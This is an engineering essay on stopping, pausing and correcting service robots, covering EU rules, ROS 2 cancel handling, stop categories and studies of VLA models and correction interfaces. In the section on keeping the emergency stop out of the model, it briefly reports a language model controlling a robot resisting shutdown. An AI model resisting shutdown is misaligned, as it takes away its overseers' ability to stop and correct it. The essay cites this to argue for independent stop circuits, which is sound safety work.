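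The care home lounge needs more than one stop control. The resident can call out from the sofa, the visitor can press a button on the robot, and the supervisor in another city can stop it over the network. These controls fail for different reasons, so a dead router or a noisy television doesn't leave everyone without a way to stop the arm. The controls help only if people know about them. A visitor would learn more from a short label on the robot, such as "Say 'stop' or press here", than from a page in the manual.

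### Which robots the EU Machinery Regulation covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, turns much of this advice into law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Sellers may still offer products that manufacturers properly placed on the market under that directive before then. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 includes one amendment, which concerns goods needed during an emergency in the EU's internal market and does not alter the requirements on stopping.

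Many home robots fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home is clearly excluded. The kitchen robot is a harder case, because the regulation doesn't define "household appliance" and may not have been drafted with a machine that has an arm and fetches drinks in mind. A manufacturer that sells the same robot to care homes can't rely on the exclusion there, because that use isn't domestic. Designing both versions to the stricter rules is safest.

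The regulation wouldn't have applied to the restaurant in California, but its requirements are still a useful way to examine what happened there.

### Checking the robot against the regulation

The requirements in Annex III set goals without giving figures. For example, they don't define "quickly accessible" in seconds. This table lists checks based on them for the robot that fetches the soda.

| Section | What it requires | Check |
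|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6(g) | Where relevant, the machine communicates its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand | Before the arm moves, can the resident tell which can the robot will take, and why? |
| 1.2.1 | Nothing prevents the machine from stopping after a stop command | Press stop just before the planner sends its next instruction. Does the arm stay still when the instruction arrives? |
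| 1.2.2 | People can see and identify the controls and use them without hesitation | Ask a visitor who has never seen the robot to stop it. Do they go straight to the right control? |
| 1.2.2 | Where there is a hazard, a control works only by deliberate action | Bump into the robot and brush against its screen. Does anything start? |
| 1.2.4.1 | Stop takes priority over start | Have one person press stop while another asks for a soda. Which command wins? |
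| 1.2.4.2 | If the motors keep their power during a stop, the machine monitors and maintains the stop | Pause the robot with a can in the air. Does the arm stay where it is? |
| 1.2.4.3 | Resetting the emergency stop only permits a restart | Press the button, then release it. Does the robot wait for a new start command? |
| 1.2.6 | Losing the power supply or the network creates no hazard | Switch off the Wi-Fi in the middle of a reach. Does the button on the robot still work? |
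| 3.2.4 | A remote supervisor can start the machine only with a view of the area | Cover the cameras. Does the robot refuse a remote start? |

The requirement to communicate planned actions gives "what it is going to do and why" as an example, which is close to what target highlighting and spoken reports provide. However, it applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy, and it isn't clear that this includes a robot whose neural networks stay fixed after it leaves the factory. It also extends only to communication with "operators", a term that covers people who operate, install, clean or repair the machine. A resident who gives the robot an order probably counts as an operator, but a visitor sitting nearby doesn't, even if the arm passes close to them.

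The same section tells manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A robot that is safe only if the resident watches every reach would be hard to reconcile with that instruction. This supports marking the chosen can and asking a question when a mistake would be serious, because both let the resident look up briefly and return to the paperwork.

The check on the planner matters because the planner generates new instructions throughout a task. If "stop" only interrupts the current movement, the next instruction may restart the arm. The stop has to block all later instructions until someone deliberately lifts it, and the block has to be in software or hardware that the planner can't change.

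Section 1.2.2 also applies to the controls that start a movement. If a control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This bears directly on the employee's account of the Haidilao incident. A screen that asked "Crazy dance: is there a metre of free space all round?" would have given the person who pressed the wrong button a second chance. (AgiBot recommends at least that much clear space around an X2.)

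Robots with several controls need a rule for conflicts between them. On AgiBot's X2, the remote control takes priority over the app, and the app over voice. Under the regulation, using one control position normally locks out the others, except for stop controls. A ranking like the X2's is therefore fine for ordinary commands, such as choosing a dance, but a spoken "stop" has to work even while somebody else is steering with the remote.

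The emergency stop has the most detailed requirements. People must be able to identify, see and quickly reach the control, and it must work in every operating mode. It must also stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A three-button combination on a game controller would probably not be easy enough to identify, see and reach if it were the robot's only emergency stop. A robot that collapses when stopped may create an additional risk for people standing next to it.

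A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk, for example because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. A small, slow robot that an ordinary stop control halts just as quickly might be exempt. The manufacturer would have to show this in its risk assessment, and I expect few robots with strong arms would qualify.

The regulation also requires the emergency stop to back up other safeguards, not replace them. Ideally, the dance at Haidilao wouldn't have started so close to a table. The more expensive version of the X2, the Ultra, has a laser scanner and a depth camera that measure the distance to nearby objects. A robot with such sensors could check the space before a vigorous movement and choose a gentler one if something was in the way.

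### The remote supervisor

Section 3.2.4 covers remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery. Where it applies, the supervision system may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. To take these actions, the supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, either directly or through cameras. The system must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need their intervention. The machine must not operate if supervision isn't active.

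In the care home, the supervisor could therefore stop the arm on its way to the melon soda. Guiding the arm to the lemon soda instead would go beyond supervision, so the manufacturer would have to treat it as remote operation, with its own controls and safeguards. The care home also has to plan for lost connections, because a robot that depends on a supervisor in another city can't keep fetching drinks when the link is down. Staff need to know that this is why it has stopped.

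An alert is useful only if the supervisor can judge it. "Arm near obstacle" might appear hundreds of times a day. Showing the supervisor the planner's instruction, the marked can and the resident's original words side by side would let them spot a misheard order, which no safety sensor could detect. Sending audio from a care home lounge raises privacy problems, so it may be better to send only a transcript of the order.

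### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people responsible for oversight must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

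The article applies to fewer robots than its wording might suggest. AI in a robot is high-risk mainly if it is a safety component of a product that falls under listed EU laws and needs assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation reserves one of its strictest assessment procedures for systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The robot may well fall under Article 14 if a learned model determines when the arm must stop for a child, but it probably doesn't by this route if the model only selects the can and a conventional safety sensor stops the arm. Some uses are high-risk whatever the product, including emotion recognition, which a companion robot might do.

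The Act as adopted set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in products of this kind. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a postponement that could last until 2 August 2028, so manufacturers need to check the amended text for the date and for how the Act treats machinery. Waiting for the date makes little sense for a robot that also falls under the Machinery Regulation, which will require a stop control from January 2027.

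### Standards for service robots

Laws of this kind leave the technical detail to standards. The closest standard for service robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. ISO has prepared a replacement that covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots, and includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. In June 2026, it was a final draft in the approval phase. A designer starting now should work from the draft, since the new edition will probably be in force by the time the robot goes on sale.

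IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers transparency instead of stopping. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels involve documentation and training material. At level 3, the user can ask why the robot has just done something and get an immediate answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 it continuously explains its behaviour and adapts to the user's needs.

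These levels help a manufacturer state precisely what it is promising, but a higher level isn't always better. Someone doing paperwork, for example, may not want continuous explanations. The level 3 question also comes after the action, when the robot may already have spilled soda into the laptop. A robot could meet level 3 and still give no warning before reaching for the wrong can.

*Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports on draft Chinese rules that would give humanoids a one-click switch to turn off their emotions, out of concern about distorted emotional bonds between people and robots. This switch would not stop the robot's movement. If it and the motion stop are similar buttons placed side by side, or similar phrases, someone in a hurry may use the wrong one and leave the robot moving.

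## Making the robot stop in a safe state

The kitchen example allowed 0.6 seconds for the robot to halt after a stop command. How long a real robot takes depends largely on how many pieces of software the command passes through to reach the motors. The robot also has to end up in a safe state, one in which it can remain without hurting anyone or damaging anything. Whether halting achieves this depends on what the robot was doing at the time. An arm can safely stand still over an empty counter, but not while the can in its gripper empties over the laptop.

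### From the command to the motors

Three layers of software run while the arm reaches for a can: the planner, the VLA and the motor controller, which drives the joints towards the VLA's latest output position. A stop command has to take effect in all three.

If a stop command reaches only the planner, the arm finishes the current step. Hu and colleagues recommend calling the planner every 4 to 8 seconds, so a command that waits for the next call may take effect after the gripper has closed. If the command reaches only the VLA, the arm stops, but the planner still has an unfinished task and may send the same grasp instruction again. If it reaches only the motor controller, the arm holds still while the VLA keeps producing target positions, and the arm may lurch towards the newest one when someone releases the hold.

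The motor controller should act first because it is closest to the motors. The software can then discard any queued movements, end the step and signal to the planner that the errand is over.

### A cancel is a request

On a robot that runs ROS 2, the cancel button in an app usually sends a cancel request to the program carrying out the goal, which can refuse it. In the Python library, which ROS's *Actions* documents, the programmer can supply a function that accepts or rejects each cancel request. Without one, the library rejects them all. New goals are accepted by default, so if the programmer leaves both defaults in place, users can give the robot a goal but can't cancel it with the button. In C++, the programmer at least has to choose how to handle cancel requests, because ROS's *Writing an action server and client (C++)* lists a cancel function as a requirement for an action server.

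A cancel can also fail because it comes too late. ROS's *action_msgs/srv/CancelGoal Service* includes a reply code for goals that have already ended. Suppose the user presses cancel just as the robot reaches the counter. The driving goal has already succeeded, so the cancel has no effect, and the planner moves on to the grasp. The user then sees the arm start to move despite having pressed cancel. To prevent this, the app has to cancel the whole errand, including steps that haven't started.

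According to Docs.rs' *rclrs 0.7.0*, the documentation for a Rust version of the library, accepting a cancel means only that the server "will try to cancel the goal". How soon it tries depends on how often the program checks for a cancel. The example in the C++ tutorial, which calculates a series of numbers, checks once on each pass through its loop, at one pass a second. That delay is harmless when the output is numbers, but if a programmer copied the loop for a robot arm, the arm could keep moving for up to a second after the program accepted the cancel, and for half a second on average.

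According to the ROS design document, quoted in *What does "ACCEPTED" and "CANCELING" states do in the action state machine?*, the time between accepting a cancel request and ending the goal allows for any "clean up" that the programmer has defined. The developer asked where in the program this belonged. In the tutorial's loop, it would go straight after the check for a cancel. For an arm, cleaning up means at least slowing down smoothly, and perhaps putting down what it holds.

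### Halting a behaviour tree

Many robots organise their steps in a behaviour tree, a plan whose branches set the order of the steps and end in actions and checks. ROS's *nav2_behavior_tree* gives a small example from Nav2, in which one branch works out a path and then follows it. The software goes through the tree every 10 milliseconds by default and can check for a cancel request each time, so this layer adds almost no delay.

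To stop the robot, the software halts the behavior tree. According to ROS's *Template Class BtActionServer*, this calls a halt function in each step that is still running. The step's programmer decides what happens next. ROS's *BT::StatefulActionNode Class Reference* describes the preferred type of action for steps that take time. This type has a separate function for cleaning up after a halt, which the programmer has to write but can leave empty. If it is empty, the step counts as over in the tree while the arm continues with its last command.

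ROS's *Template Class BtActionNode* describes a type of Nav2 step that cancels its ROS 2 action if the action is still running when the tree halts. This is still only a request, and the program that moves the arm can reject it. Nav2 also has a default time limit for cancelling actions during a halt. Without a limit, one program that never responds could hold up everything else. But when the time runs out, the tree has no confirmation that the arm has stopped. The display should get that confirmation from the joint sensors.

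### Three stop categories

Designers choose separately what the motors do during a stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | An arm carrying an open can | A humanoid in mid-stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once | Brakes catch the arm with a jolt, or it sags if it has none | It collapses |
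| 1 | The robot comes to a controlled stop, then the motors lose power | The arm slows smoothly and the brakes take over | It can crouch or sit down before the power goes |
| 2 | The robot comes to a controlled stop and the motors keep their power | The arm holds the can upright | It finishes its step and keeps its balance on the spot |

The category numbers are not a safety ranking. Category 0 is the most certain to end powered motion, because it works even if the software has crashed. Category 2 is the gentlest, but the robot stays still only as long as its controller works properly. A pause or a cancel can be category 2, since the robot will probably move again soon. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires them to be category 0 or 1.

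Cutting the power affects the gripper as well as the arm. Some grippers stay closed without power, for example because a spring or self-locking screw holds the fingers in place. Others go slack and drop what they are holding. A category 1 stop brakes the robot smoothly but then cuts the power, which would make the second kind of gripper drop a drink. A robot that carries drinks and uses this stop therefore needs a gripper that stays closed without power.

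### When freezing or cutting the power does harm

A robot can still do harm after it stops moving. If it freezes while pouring soda into a glass, the can stays tilted and the soda keeps flowing until the can is empty, so the robot has to turn the can upright before it holds still. If the gripper has closed on someone's fingers, freezing keeps them trapped, so the robot should let go.

A robot that supports a person is harder to stop safely. Suppose it is helping a care home resident out of a chair when someone presses stop. Cutting power to the motors would remove the support while the resident is leaning on it, and freezing the arms would leave the resident halfway up, on legs that may not hold them for long. Slowly lowering the resident back into the chair would usually be best, though the robot would then keep moving for several seconds after the command.

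A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If the joints lock mid-stride, it topples, and if they lose power, it collapses, as AgiBot's X2 does after an emergency stop. To stop safely mid-stride, the robot first has to lower its raised foot to the ground.

No single response is right in all these cases, so the designer has to define a safe state for each step of a task. An empty arm can hold still, but an arm gripping a can must either keep holding it or put it down.

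### Putting the can down first

When the Mirror Eyes robot's keyword detector detects a word such as "stop", Krüger and colleagues' software first ends the exchange with the language model so that no new orders arrive. The robot then puts down whatever it is holding, and its arms stop. Its eyes show a loading animation after an interruption, which at least suggests to the user that the robot has received the command even if an arm is still moving.

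Putting the object down before stopping leaves the gripper empty, so nobody has to take a can out of it afterwards. However, the robot keeps moving after the stop command. Krüger and colleagues do not report for how long, but it might be roughly 2.5 seconds, assuming 1 second to move the can 30 cm sideways to a free spot at 0.3 metres per second, 1 second to lower it 20 cm to the counter at 0.2 metres per second, and 0.5 seconds to open the gripper. If the robot has not yet grasped anything when the user stops it, the routine adds no time.

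The routine could also do harm. If someone shouts "stop" because a child has put a hand on the counter under the can, the robot lowers the can onto the hand. A keyword detector can't distinguish this "stop" from one said after an ordinary change of mind. It would be safer for the robot to halt with the can upright, wait a moment, announce "I'm going to put the can down" and then do so unless somebody objects. An emergency stop should omit the lowering step.

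### How far the hand travels

During a stop, the hand first continues at full speed until the command takes effect, then slows down. If it brakes evenly, its average speed while braking is half its original speed, so

*stopping distance = speed × delay + ½ × speed × braking time*

The values in this table are assumptions, not measurements from a particular robot.

| Speed | Delay | Braking time | Travel during the delay | Travel while braking | Total |
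|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.45 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 0.025 m | 0.05 m | 0.075 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 0.20 m | 0.025 m | 0.225 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 0.40 m | 0.025 m | 0.425 m |

The hand travels 45 cm with the long delay, far enough to reach a can that was well out of its range when the user spoke. The short delay reduces this to 7.5 cm, slightly more than the width of a soda can, which is a bigger reduction than halving the speed would give.

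Halving the braking time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds shortens the stopping distance by only 2.5 cm and may itself cause a spill. Slowing from 0.5 metres per second to zero in 0.2 seconds is a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, which tilts the surface of a drink by about 14 degrees. In a glass 7 cm wide, the liquid rises almost 1 cm up one side, and sloshing can take it higher. Braking in 0.1 seconds doubles the rise.

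The two delays in the table come from how robots play back chunks, the short runs of movements that a VLA outputs. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid with 16 movements in each chunk and demonstrations recorded at 20 movements a second. At that rate, a chunk lasts 0.8 seconds. If the software checks for a stop only between chunks, a command that arrives at the start of a chunk waits 0.8 seconds, and the average wait is 0.4 seconds. If the software checks before every movement, the longest wait is 0.05 seconds.

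The program that plays back the chunk only has to be able to abandon it partway through and hand over to the motor controller, which brakes the arm. This doesn't require a faster model.

In the kitchen example, the user finishes saying "stop" at 5.0 seconds and the gripper closes on the open can at 6.0 seconds. Even if the robot recognised the word instantly, the arm would stop at 6.0 seconds, after a 0.8-second delay and 0.2 seconds of braking, which is just too late. With a check before every movement, the arm would stop at 5.25 seconds, leaving 0.75 seconds to recognise the word.

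### A model that listens for "stop"

A robot can't obey a spoken "stop" if the model that understands speech is busy moving the arm. VITA-E avoids this problem by running two copies of the same model. The active copy carries out the task, while the standby copy listens. When the user says stop, the standby copy outputs a halt token, a marker that the surrounding software treats as a command. The software then ends the active copy's loop, so it produces no more movements, and sends a final halt command to the robot.

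To teach the model to produce the halt token, the researchers inserted requests such as "Stop!" at random points in recordings of tasks and trained the model to answer with the token and a short acknowledgement. In the same test, the model responded correctly to none of the requests to stop before this training and to all of them afterwards.

What the paper calls an emergency stop worked in all 30 trials on a physical humanoid. This is much better evidence than the three words in Sangchai and colleagues' test, but the 95% confidence interval still allows for a system that misses up to 12% of commands.

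Liu and colleagues describe the halt as instantaneous, but they report only whether it worked, not how long it took. The robot's spoken answers took 2.26 seconds on average. A halt may well be faster, since the halt token is the first thing the model outputs. If it took as long as a spoken answer, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel more than a metre before it began to brake.

The robot also switched correctly from one task to another in 28 of 30 trials (93.3%). In the failures, the model misclassified the new order as conversation and answered it aloud while the arm carried on with the old task. None of the 30 stop trials failed in this way, but if a user shouts "Not that one!" instead of "Stop!", the robot might reply and keep reaching for the can.

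Despite its name, this function is closer to a cancel command than to an emergency stop, because it works only if the microphone, the neural network and the connection between the computer and the robot all work.

### VLAs that act without a valid instruction

Deleting a VLA's instruction may not stop the robot. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) tested six trained models in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Each model ran 200 times with an empty instruction, starting from slightly different arrangements of the objects. All six moved the arm every time. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of their runs. The sixth rarely completed a task, but it touched the stove first in 198 of its 200 runs.

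VLAs behave this way because they learn from demonstrations in which every instruction comes with a movement. Some developers also remove the moments when the robot stands still, so the training data contain no examples of having nothing to do. When a VLA receives an instruction that it can't carry out, it does something else. Jang and colleagues gave two of the models instructions such as "eat the cream cheese", and the models completed one of the ordinary tasks in 61% and 73% of the runs.

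The researchers tried three remedies:

- They began each instruction with a sentence telling the model to stay still if it had no task. No model ever held still as a result, and one model's success on real tasks fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.
- They added a check that compared the model's first chunk with the one it produced for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked well for five models. For the sixth, it blocked 22% of real tasks and let through 34% of the runs with a nonsense instruction.
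- They trained one model to hold still when it received no task. Across three training runs, it never completed a task after an empty, vague or nonsense instruction, but in two of the three the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. It still set off when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

These tests, run in one simulated kitchen, examined whether the VLA would start moving. None of them deleted an instruction while the robot was reaching. But because the model moved when its instruction was empty, there is no reason to expect that deleting the instruction would stop it. Sending "stop" as a new instruction looks equally unreliable, because the model may treat it as another phrase that doesn't match a task. The software should block the model's movement commands before they reach the motors, whatever the instruction is.

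### Refusing at the start and stopping midway

Another approach is to train the VLA itself to stop. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (November 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied this for tasks that a robot must never do. In simulation, they let an ordinary VLA begin a prohibited task, then handed control to a version trained not to do the task. The handover came either shortly after the gripper began to close or about halfway between that point and the end of the task.

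One version had learned to refuse by returning the arm to its starting position. It never turned on the stove when it controlled the robot from the beginning, but when it took over partway through, it did so in 97.5% of early handovers and all later ones. With a wine bottle in the gripper, it did not complete the prohibited task of putting the bottle on the rack, but 65% of later handovers ended in a physical incident, such as dropping the bottle.

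| After the later handover | Ordinary VLA | Trained to refuse | Trained to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned on the stove | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put the bottle on the rack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Physical incident with the bottle task | 0% | 65% | 0% |

This result probably occurred because the refusal training for the stove used only demonstrations that stopped before the robot touched the stove. The model had learned to avoid approaching it, but not what to do once the robot's hand was there.

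The third version in the table used the researchers' own method. They took demonstrations of a prohibited task from beginning to end and replaced every movement with an order to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They then trained the model on these altered demonstrations and on normal demonstrations of the permitted tasks, giving both equal weight:

*total error = error in holding still + error on permitted tasks*

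Both terms are necessary. Without the second, the robot also failed at every permitted task. The holding examples also had to cover the whole task. When they came only from before the grasp, the model still completed the prohibited task in about 99% of handovers. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task reduced this to 0.6%.

Across 11 prohibited tasks, the full method reduced the average completion rate after a handover from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded incidents. The robot still succeeded at 93% to 97% of permitted tasks, about as often as before.

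The few failures were concentrated in one task, picking up a bowl standing between a plate and a small dish and putting it on the plate. The model completed this task 27.5% of the time after the later handover. Holding also became less reliable with time, as the share of runs that ended with the gripper still touching this bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5% when the researchers doubled the length of the test. The definition of an incident was also fairly generous, since an object generally had to fall more than 10 cm to count as dropped.

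In this simulation, the model held still because it recognised a prohibited task that it had learned not to do. No user said "stop" or pressed a button, so the results don't show whether a user could stop a permitted task, such as fetching a soda, after changing their mind or seeing a mistake. The method also teaches only holding still. The researchers left putting objects down, or backing away from contact, to future work.

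A secondary result of the study is more useful for user commands. When ordinary software ordered the arm to hold still, the object in the gripper ended up an average of 1.3 cm from its position at the handover, compared with 3.1 cm for the trained model. The comparison is biased toward the ordinary software because the study included only tasks for which the software's hold had worked. Still, when a person has already decided that the robot should stop, a fixed order to hold still works at least as well as a model trained to do so.

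### Keeping the emergency stop out of the model

People often need to stop a robot because its model has made a mistake, so an emergency stop that depends on the same model may fail when they need it. A second copy of the model, as in VITA-E, helps if the first is busy, but both copies have had the same training and may misinterpret the same words. Researchers have also seen a language model in control of a robot resist shutdown. An emergency stop that bypasses the model works the same way whatever the model is doing, and engineers can test it without predicting what the model will do.

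The emergency stop button should signal a separate safety circuit, which brakes the arm and then cuts power to the motors after a fixed time, even if the braking has failed. The planner and the VLA should receive notice of the stop only afterwards, so that they can update the display and, once someone has reset the button and restarted the robot, plan how to continue.

A spoken or app-based cancel can still go through the ordinary software, which keeps track of the can and is able to put it down. As a backstop, the motor controller should brake the arm without waiting any longer for the software if the joint sensors still show movement half a second after a cancel, unless the robot is carrying out a planned clean-up such as lowering the can.

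A simple safety circuit doesn't detect what the robot is holding or who is leaning on it, so the hardware needs brakes that engage when the power goes and a gripper that stays closed without it. If the robot lifts people, its frame has to carry their weight without power, and staff need a way to lower them by hand. Two-legged robots are the hardest to stop safely because they need working software to get to the ground without falling. Until their makers can show that a simple, separate controller does this reliably, a care home has a good reason to choose a robot on wheels.

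## Correcting and resuming the task after an interruption

Suppose the arm has stopped with the melon soda in its gripper. The laptop is safe, but the user still has no drink and the robot is holding the wrong can. The robot's next action should depend on why someone stopped it, but it can't infer the reason from the word "stop" alone.

The robot can abandon the task, undo part of it, resume it, retry the step that went wrong or take a new instruction. Each option depends on different stored information.

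| Option | Example | What the robot must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | The user no longer wants a drink | What it is holding and what it has left open, such as a fridge door |
| Undo | It picked up the wrong can | The steps it has completed, where each object stood before, and which steps it can't reverse |
| Resume | Someone needed to get past | The unfinished step and the steps after it |
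| Retry | The can slipped out of the gripper | The step, how it tried it and, if known, why it failed |
| New instruction | "The other can" | The original request, the conversation so far and what is in the gripper |

One remark can require several of these actions. When a user says "the other can", the robot has to put the melon soda back, pick up the lemon soda and then finish the original errand by bringing it to the table.

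Standard robot software doesn't keep all this information. None of the seven goal states in ROS 2 means "paused", so a designer who wants a pause has to build one, for example by cancelling the current goal and sending a new one later. In the meantime, the planner has to store the rest of the errand.

The robot's memory of the scene may also be out of date. Someone may have moved the lemon soda while the arm was stopped, so the robot should look again before it resumes. Playing a movement backwards may not be a safe way to undo a step, because a child may now be standing where the arm came from. Some steps, such as pouring soda into a glass, cannot be undone.

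### From CoBot to ExpressMM

Sun, Coltin and Veloso found that the CoBot robots were originally hard to interrupt because they persisted too much in finishing their tasks. *Interruptible Autonomy*, their paper, described software that let people interrupt them. According to the summary in *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot registered an interruption when a person stopped it and began to speak. It matched the words to a command and then rearranged its list of tasks. People could ask what it was doing, cancel the task, insert another to be done at once or add one for later.

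CoBot needed to store only a list of tasks because it had no hands and so never had to put back an object it had picked up by mistake. Sun and colleagues demonstrated the four kinds of command, which shows that the software can work but not how often it misunderstands people.

A robot with hands needs a way to undo its steps. *Do This Instead* (Thierauf and colleagues, 2024) describes software that recognises a correction, replaces the original goal or action, and adds undo steps where necessary. The researchers tested its understanding online by showing people a scene with blocks, tools or places on a map, together with an instruction and a correction, and asking them to choose the object or place the speaker meant. According to Pashangpour and colleagues, the software's choices matched theirs in most cases. The online study didn't test whether a robot could carry out the undo steps.

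*Hi Robot*, by Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), lets people correct the robot in their own words. Its planner gives a vision-language-action (VLA) model a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. If someone says "that's not trash" while the robot is clearing away a bowl, the planner can use the camera images to identify what "that" refers to and have the arm put the bowl back down. After a remark such as "leave it alone", the user can tell the robot when to return to the earlier command, so the robot doesn't have to decide this itself, but the user has to remember to tell it.

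Recordings of robots at work don't include what a user might have said, so Shi and colleagues used another model to generate these remarks. They cut the recordings into actions of one to three seconds and gave the model the camera images and a label for each action. The model then generated something a user could have said to prompt that action. A planner trained without these generated remarks ignored corrections such as "this is not trash".

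The researchers tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each of the planner's commands fitted the request and the scene. On average, accuracy was more than 40% higher than when the planner was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. GPT-4o sometimes commanded the robot to pick up another object while its gripper was still full. A VLA without a planner didn't react to remarks made during the task.

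GPT-4o is an old model, so this gap is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The accuracy scores also cover whole trials, including commands unrelated to a correction, so they don't measure how often corrections worked.

ExpressMM also combines a planner with a VLA. When the user gives a new instruction, the planner receives it along with the current scene and the whole conversation since the robot started up, then writes a new plan to replace the remaining steps of the old one. The conversation helps it interpret a phrase like "the other one". But the planner gets no separate list of completed steps, so it must infer what the robot has already done from the images and the conversation.

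To test the system, a researcher worked with a small wheeled robot in front of a university class. The robot followed the researcher, held and returned objects, and helped with a simple assembly job. Twenty-three students then filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, the median was 4 for clarity, 3.5 for usefulness, and 3 for trust, safety and comfort. The students saw only one version of the robot, so there is nothing to compare these scores with.

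The demonstration provides very little evidence about corrections. None of the 19 questionnaire statements concerned interrupting or redirecting the robot, and Pashangpour and colleagues don't report how many corrections the robot received or followed. The students also never had to find the right words while the arm was moving.

Two of the trust results are hard to interpret. The statements "I would not trust the robot to safely hold objects" and "I felt the robot did not behave in a predictable manner" both had a median of 4. Pashangpour and colleagues take the first score to mean that students had doubts and the second to mean that they found the robot predictable. Both interpretations can be right only if the researchers reversed the second score but not the first. If 4 means agreement with both statements, the students found the robot unpredictable, and if the researchers had already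 reversed both scores, the students trusted it to hold objects.

### A button that means "something failed"

A user can report a mistake without explaining it. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*. In a simulated restaurant, a mobile robot with an arm took orders from groups of customers and served them. Some customers changed their orders or made unexpected requests. The planner, again GPT-4o, chose one action at a time, such as moving or grasping, from a fixed set and paired it with an object or place. Before each choice, it received a list of the actions so far.

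In the first experiment, customers had no way to point out a mistake. In the second, they had a tablet with a single button, which signalled only that something had failed. When someone pressed it, the planner received the order and the list of completed actions, and had to infer what had gone wrong and choose new actions. For example, if the robot had picked up the wrong drink, it could go back and look for the right one.

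Customers can press the button without working out or explaining what went wrong, but this gives the planner little information about the error. If the kitchen robot has misheard "lemon" as "melon", its record looks normal and the button press is the only sign of a mistake, so the robot should ask for the order again. Terashima and colleagues say the button can be used for both misheard orders and misrecognised objects, but they don't say which it fixed more often.

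| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 | 133 |
| Tasks | 38 | 50 |
| Succeeded without a button press | 21 (55%) | 35 (70%) |
| Succeeded after a button press | – | 8 (16%) |
| Total successes | 21 (55%) | 43 (86%) |
| Questionnaires returned | 36 | 36 |
| The robot's behaviour was unexpected (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| I felt anxious about its behaviour at times (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.2 |

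### How much of the improvement came from the button

The button accounts for about 16 of the 31 percentage points of improvement that Terashima and colleagues credit to it. The success rate rose from 55% in the first experiment to 86%, but only eight of the 43 successes depended on the button. Without those eight, the robot would have succeeded in 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%.

The other 15 points need a different explanation, because the button gave the robot no information until someone pressed it. The two experiments had different participants, and one group may have spoken more clearly or ordered things that were easier to recognise. The 15 points could also be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests, but comparing 35 out of 50 with 21 out of 38 gives a p-value of about 0.2. The full difference, 43 out of 50 against 21 out of 38, is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002 by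 Fisher's exact test), but this doesn't show what caused it.

The 16 points are a better estimate of the button's effect, because they come from tasks that had gone wrong before someone stepped in. With only 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 29 points.

In the second experiment, 15 tasks went wrong at first. Customers pressed the button eight times and the robot recovered eight tasks, so every press seems to have worked. Nobody reported the fault in the other seven tasks, so customers caught 8 of 15 faults, or 53% (95% confidence interval 27% to 79%).

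A better planner would not have rescued those seven tasks, because it received no signal that anything was wrong. Terashima and colleagues write that some customers didn't notice the failure. Others, especially elementary school children, tended not to press the button even when the robot had failed. Children also found the robot's next action harder to understand than adults did (3.5 against 4.1 out of 5). All of these customers were at an event where they watched the robot closely, so someone doing paperwork would probably miss more. Terashima and colleagues conclude that the robot needs to show its state clearly enough for people to understand it at a glance.

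### Whether the button made people less anxious

The average anxiety rating fell from 3.1 to 2.2, although more than 90% of the participants never pressed the button. Terashima and colleagues conclude that just having a way to correct the robot makes people less anxious. The 90% figure counts individuals, but people took part in groups. Someone pressed the button in 8 of the 50 tasks, so still only 16% of the groups used it.

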